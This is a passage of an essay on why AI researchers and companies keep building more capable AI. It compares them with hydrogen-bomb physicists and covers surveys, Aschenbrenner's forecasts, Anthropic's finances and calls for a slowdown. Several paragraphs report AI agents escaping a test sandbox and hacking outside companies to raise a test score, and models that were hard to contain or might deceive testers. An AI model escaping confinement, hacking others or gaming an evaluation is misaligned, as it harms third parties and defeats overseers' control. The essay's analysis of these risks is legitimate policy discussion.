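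These cases show that some people leave despite good pay and interesting problems. But their objections concerned copyright and military use, and a person could hold them and still think more capable AI was an excellent thing to build. None of the three cases involved giving up an exciting line of research because it might end in catastrophe, as Adamala and Glass did with mirror life. Google gave up a contract, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a field of research.

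### What researchers told the surveys

Hinton and Nielsen's acquaintance may not be typical, so several groups have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The unpaid survey ran in English for a month in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of the people invited. Of those responses, 77 per cent came from universities and research organisations, so the companies that build the most powerful systems are thinly represented.

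Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 per cent named existential risk, meaning that advanced AI might cause extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. Another 4 per cent named the problem of controlling AI or aligning it with human values. More people named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) or misinformation (8.8 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. They may be right, but respondents could name only one worry and were not asked how likely any outcome was, so someone who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance could still have answered "misinformation".

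An older survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, did ask for probabilities. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offering payment and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, took part. One question asked for the chance that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent in one version of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

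The two teams distrust each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think it misleading to treat researchers as forecasters. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites its survey's higher response rate, and reports that the median was still 5 per cent among people who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people had flooded the survey, but a poor one to Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If he is right, many researchers who wrote "5 per cent" never held that belief firmly enough for it to affect their work, which would make their decision to carry on less puzzling.

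Some surveys suggest that AI researchers are often both worried and optimistic about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate those risks. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and, according to a summary by O'Donovan's team, found that the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

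Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29 per cent of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and about four in ten disagreed. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want to slow down, since some may have been content with the current speed. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

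### The belief that AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. They did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that it was inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes "a sense of technological inevitability" in the field.

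Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of the others). People who are sure AGI is coming understandably fear it more. Their wish for speed is odder, unless they think that restraint is futile and the benefits might as well arrive sooner. The survey can't show whether the belief or the wish for speed came first. People who are eager to build AGI may take comfort in thinking that nobody could prevent it, as Oppenheimer may have taken comfort in calling the atomic bomb an "organic necessity".

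Some AI researchers also support Teller's division of labour, in which scientists explore and society decides what to do with the results. In nearly a quarter of the written answers, respondents blamed misuse or overuse of AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence in the survey of a "division of moral labour". But two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which is more responsibility than Teller would have accepted.

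### Telling the motives apart

These surveys mostly covered risks, benefits and speed, and none seems to have included a question about why researchers do the work. Evidence of their motives therefore has to come from what they do, preferably in situations where different motives would lead them to act differently.

Curiosity and the wish to do good usually motivate the same work in AI. At the Royal Society meeting in 2015, Demis Hassabis, the chief founder of the AI company DeepMind, said that its mission was first to "solve intelligence" and then to use it to solve everything else, including disease and climate change. Under that plan, a researcher who wants to understand intelligence and one who wants to cure diseases would do the same work for years. They should disagree when a limited medical system offers most of the benefit at less risk. A survey of 475 members of the Association for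 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence offered a similar choice, and 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But respondents gave up nothing by stating that preference, and a researcher might choose differently when a laboratory offers the more exciting project.

Some people argue that dangerous work is better done by careful people. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, told Khatchadourian he was happy that DeepMind was among the companies most likely to succeed, because its people recognised "there are some problems". When Google bought DeepMind, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military and espionage uses. A researcher who stays for this reason should be ready to leave, or at least to object, if the employer becomes careless. Someone who keeps giving this reason no matter how the employer's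 policies change probably has another reason for staying.

Moving to safety research is a good sign that a person takes the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence about the role of curiosity, because safety researchers study the same systems and work on problems that are at least as hard. In 2023 Hinton urged "smart young people" to work on whether anyone could prevent AI from ever wanting to take over. Those who follow his advice may give up very little that they enjoy. The move would be stronger evidence if they also had to accept lower pay or lose access to the best models.

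Curiosity was easier to separate from pay and status when Hinton was young, because almost everyone else thought neural networks were hopeless. Few people working on AI today have had to choose a subject with that reputation. Hinton's departure from Google is much weaker evidence of his motives, since he was near the end of his career and had already sold his company. Newton-Rex and Balaji gave up more when they left their jobs. But resignations are evidence mainly about the people who leave. Those who stay may be curious, well paid, unworried or convinced that they are doing good, and outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart.

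People who carry on only because somebody else would do the work anyway should welcome a rule that binds everybody, so their support for such rules is a more direct test of that argument. Hinton passes it to some extent. According to Constantin, he was among about 400 scientists who asked in October 2026 for a global organisation that would decide how securely developers must confine AI models capable of hacking, and keep a list of escapes. The AI company employees who asked the US government in July to support an international effort to pace development pass it too. Other cases are more doubtful. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 experts, who broadly agreed that using AI to automate AI research was a high-priority risk because it would speed up all the others. Yet they were sceptical of red lines, limits that developers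 must not cross, and preferred rules that would make the work more transparent. They may have doubted that anyone could enforce a red line, but one would also expect people who want to see what happens next to prefer transparency to limits on their work.

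## AI companies between curiosity, profit and rivalry

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected superintelligence to differ from AGI as the hydrogen bomb differed from the atomic bomb. He thought people overrated the atomic bomb, and that the step from it to the hydrogen bomb was arguably as important as the atomic bomb itself. The atomic bomb was a more efficient way of doing what fleets of bombers already did, while the hydrogen bomb could annihilate a country.

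Aschenbrenner's short passage is historically imprecise. He calls the hydrogen bomb "The Super", the name of the design that failed, and writes that it multiplied the power of the Hiroshima bomb a thousandfold in seven years. Mike was nearly 700 times as powerful and could have devastated roughly 530 to 760 square miles, enough to cover a very large city but not most countries. His main point still holds, because designers could keep adding fuel to make bombs more powerful, and governments could build more of them.

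His argument about AI is more careful. He estimated that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year, or roughly 100,000 times over ten years. Once AI could do the researchers' work, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and might make ten years of progress in one. He thought the main obstacle would be a shortage of computers for experiments, so a millionfold increase in research effort might speed up progress only tenfold, which would still be enough for his estimate. A friend objected that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning and contribute little to the leading companies' progress. But academics lack the companies' computers, so their small contribution is mostly further evidence that computing is the obstacle.

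### How the comparison holds up

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. That would make AI more like the hydrogen bomb, which only a government could pay for. Such a project may still happen, but in December 2026 private companies build America's leading systems and decide when to train the next one. In September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). No president has yet had to decide whether to go ahead with superintelligence, as Truman had to with the hydrogen bomb.

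AI has also improved steadily, without one breakthrough like radiation implosion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Anthropic's model, Claude, managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and twelve hours in April 2026, a 180-fold increase in 25 months, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Oppenheimer said the 1951 hydrogen bomb design won him over, and steady progress in AI offers no single elegant design that could win over objectors in the same way. But it also makes it harder for them to see where to stop, since each model is only somewhat better than the last.

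Gradual progress is also harder to police. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 relied on other countries being able to detect a test. Training a more capable AI model uses a lot of electricity but produces no comparable signal.

Following the General Advisory Committee majority's advice that nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb would not have denied anyone a medicine or a useful product. Giving up superintelligence, by contrast, would deny people some useful products, because companies make more useful AI models and more dangerous ones by much the same process. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. These customers could keep the products they already have, but would lose some of the better ones they expect.

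The nuclear comparison is weakest on AI's ability to help build its successors, because a hydrogen bomb cannot design another one. Aschenbrenner predicted this ability, and that part of his forecast has held up best. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026 and more than 90 per cent of the contributions in September. In November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. People still have to direct the work, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without people.

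Bradbury and Wheeler had to coax physicists to work on the hydrogen bomb, and Feynman refused. Such refusals could matter less to a company whose AI models do much of the research, because it needs fewer people to agree to the work.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic's accounts, published ahead of its public share sale in November, give the clearest measure of the commercial pressure. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, as Financial Express reported. Growth slowed to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent the quarter before. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, having just made its first operating profit. It lost money partly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity to meet demand that its existing computers couldn't, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*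 explains.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. At the third quarter's rate, the company would need about 13 years of revenue to cover that, even if it paid for nothing else. Only about $70 billion falls due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate trouble. But the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and customers are unlikely to spend that much more on models that don't improve. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, add that some suppliers depend on outside financing, so part of the promised capacity may arrive late or cost more if lenders lose confidence.

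The American government was under no such pressure with the hydrogen bomb, because it had no shareholders to disappoint if it cancelled the project. Anthropic could slow its training and still use its computers to serve existing customers, so the commitments do not force it to build superintelligence. But they make a long pause expensive, especially if its competitors carry on. Amodei acknowledged the difficulty in a January 2026 essay, where he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", Quartz reported.

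### Competitors in America and China

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are nearly level with one another. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies at the frontier "are rarely more than a few months apart". Such small gaps give each company a reason to hurry, even if all their leaders would prefer to go slowly.

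AI companies also cite competition with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument is the competitive form of the technological imperative and has barely changed since 1949. It still depends on two rival governments failing to reach a reliable agreement.

After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the White House's steps to encourage further cooperation. He wants the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but he also wants America to keep its export controls. According to The Business Times, he has backed three bills that would tighten restrictions on exporting advanced American technology such as AI chips. Those restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate.

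A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds. Still, the talks are more than took place in January 1950, when Truman's government decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb without asking Moscow whether it would hold back if the United States did.

### How much is left for curiosity to explain

Amodei was curious about science as a boy. He told Big Technology in *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he hardly noticed the internet boom of his school years, because "I was interested in discovering fundamental scientific truth". But he gives a different reason for working on AI. He began his career as a biologist hoping to treat major diseases, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought it would be the best way to speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also mentions that his father died of a disease that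 became curable a few years later.

A chief executive who wants legislators to trust him is unlikely to write about the thrill of discovery, just as a physicist asking the army for money would be. Amodei's essays may therefore understate his curiosity, though his years as a biologist are consistent with the motive he gives.

Curiosity helps to explain why Hinton and a few others kept neural network research going until companies took it up. It explains little about why those companies now train new models every few months, although it may still influence who joins them and which problems they choose. If AI researchers lost their curiosity, their employers would still have customers, rivals and computers to pay for, and could probably keep enough staff by paying high salaries. Without investors and customers, however, even the most curious researchers could not afford to train a leading model.

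People inside the industry sometimes describe a motive other than curiosity or greed. *Being Against Handoverism*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo on "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She had told a reporter that some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. The post also includes a remark by an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, that organisations end up hastening AI whatever their original goal was. These are only impressions from people who know the industry, but several companies have since asked for such an external force.

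### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a test of hacking skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

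A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. It soon had more than 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

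The employees' open letter asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to use them yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI backed the letter in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Berg and his colleagues had asked for more in 1974, when they named particular experiments and deferred them at once. But they could rely on a small profession to follow their example, whereas an AI company that stopped alone might just fall behind.

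In September Amodei went further and said that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster, wrote "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

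Amodei's essay of 30 November turned the appeal into an outline for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess a frontier model before they start training it, before they use it internally and before they release it.
- **Testing and audits:** a government body or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block training or internal use as well as release.
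- **Embedded evaluators:** independent experts would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
- **A waiting period:** a company could not use a much stronger model to improve the next one for about 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- **Safety thresholds:** officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

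Evaluators inside the companies would play the role that instruments for detecting distant explosions played in Fermi and Rabi's proposal. The waiting period is harder to judge. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so 60 to 90 days is half to three quarters of a doubling. The wait would delay progress by less than that, because people and older models would keep working.

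Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but will use the model for safety and security research in the meantime. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and warned that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its makers had given it the right goals. Their view is closer to the General Advisory Committee's position than anything in Amodei's outline, because it implies that some systems should not exist no matter how carefully people build them.

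### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a big company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He wrote that a large laboratory with a single family of models could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

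His objection about small models is weak, because Amodei's principles cover only companies at or near the frontier. The objection is stronger for a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier, because it would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had much revenue. Other parts of the outline are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in many areas, and companies to stay liable for harm their carelessness causes even when they have followed the rules.

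Other sceptics doubt that Anthropic is giving anything up. In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus called its talk of a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric before a share sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had planned to start training, that its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that it still released new products before the sale. The shares rose on the morning of the announcement. These are fair reasons to discount the gesture, but Anthropic also warned investors in the same prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei thought it had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result.

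A company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rules against it. Amodei's support for a law that would bind Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity than the six weeks, though he has so far offered only an outline, and legislators may never turn it into law.

Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly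 as possible without losing to China. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others copy its safety practices. His reason is that they copy its speed too. Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it. He thinks his company's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast other companies would have gone without Anthropic.

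### Why withholding a model is not enough

By the end of November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed new models, according to The Business Times. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of others. Anthropic showed real restraint in holding back products it could have sold, but Tech Trenches describes the pause on release as lasting only until the company improved its software for detecting misuse.

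In November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to stop training new models entirely, and others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

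The companies could not easily have learned this in advance. To train a model, a company feeds a large network enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Developers do not program the model's abilities individually. They can try an idea on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, and Aschenbrenner is right that general performance has improved quite predictably with more computing. But that trend does not show whether a particular model will deceive its testers, so the company has to train the model and test it to find out.

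Bradbury held that only building the hydrogen bomb could settle whether it was feasible. AI developers are in a similar position, although small models give them better partial answers than the physicists had. Amodei uses this point to explain why he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones, he argues, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology, while current models are a "gold mine" of insight. That is plausible, but each generation will be more informative than the last, so the same argument could justify putting off a slowdown at every stage.

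A hydrogen bomb stays where it is if nobody explodes it, but an AI model can do harm while its developers are still finding out what it can do, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out during a test. A thief could also copy the model's weights, and Anthropic gave the need to protect them better as a reason for its delay. A company can also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, so not selling it may not slow development at all.

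An AI model's discoveries can become public even when the model has not been released. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

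Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and Amodei's principles therefore cover training and internal use. A law that covered only release would let the least cautious company train whatever it liked in private. This would be a version of the unilateralist's curse, and outsiders might not notice it.

### The dispute over inevitability

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bostrom had already stated the idea of inevitability more exactly in *Superintelligence* (2014). His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

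The conjecture does not cover when technologies will be developed, who will develop them, or in what order. Even if it is true, it therefore does not support an executive's belief that a rival will build superintelligence within three years. Bostrom himself thought the order of development mattered a great deal, and wanted people to delay dangerous technologies and hurry protective ones. The conjecture is also nearly impossible to refute, because a supporter can describe any technology that people have forgone as one they have not developed yet.

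Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, disputes the claim that people never hold back from valuable technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists many that people have slowed or forgone, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and much medical research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against one kind of streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year. Countries have mostly avoided human genetic engineering without a treaty, even though it might have made them more competitive.

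Grace's examples show that value alone does not make a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the technologies had both large markets and rival governments that feared coming second. Some may also have been less useful than they looked, as Sundial was, and she concedes that this may be true of biological and chemical weapons.

Bostrom and Grace can both be right, since a technology can be delayed for fifty years and still be completed eventually. The important question for policy is how long restraint could last. Training a leading model currently takes vast computing facilities, which are easier for governments to find than the small laboratories that Joy feared. But Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. After four years it would be about a hundredth of the original amount,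 and many more organisations could afford it. A slowdown that relied only on watching the largest facilities would therefore get harder to enforce each year.

Grace also doubts that a race is always in the racers' interest. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose that a country values getting superintelligence first at 100, seeing its rival get it first at 40, a safe joint slowdown at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If either side races, there is a chance *p* of catastrophe. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the 70 from a joint slowdown when *p* is above 30 per cent. If the rival races, joining in is worth 70(1 − *p*), given an even chance of winning, while holding back is worth 40(1 − *p*).

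When the risk of extinction is high enough, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and would race otherwise. The numbers are only illustrative, and the risk needed is lower if a country considers extinction much worse than getting nothing. People who agree that there is a race can therefore disagree about whether a treaty would hold. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent expects both sides to cheat, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent thinks they mainly need ways to check on each other.

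In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they doubt that capability is the right thing to argue about, because they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They want governments to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Like Brown and Duguid, they separate what a technology can do from what people do with it, and the history of nuclear power supports their view.

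Their view works best for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes to jobs or medicine, because a hospital has to choose to use an AI system. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will end in superintelligence. Institutions can control the pace of that automation only if they can influence what happens inside the companies, because once a new model finishes training, a laboratory can use it that same day to help develop the next one. The view works less well for effects that don't depend on adoption, such as the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs by AI agents that neither company had chosen to use.
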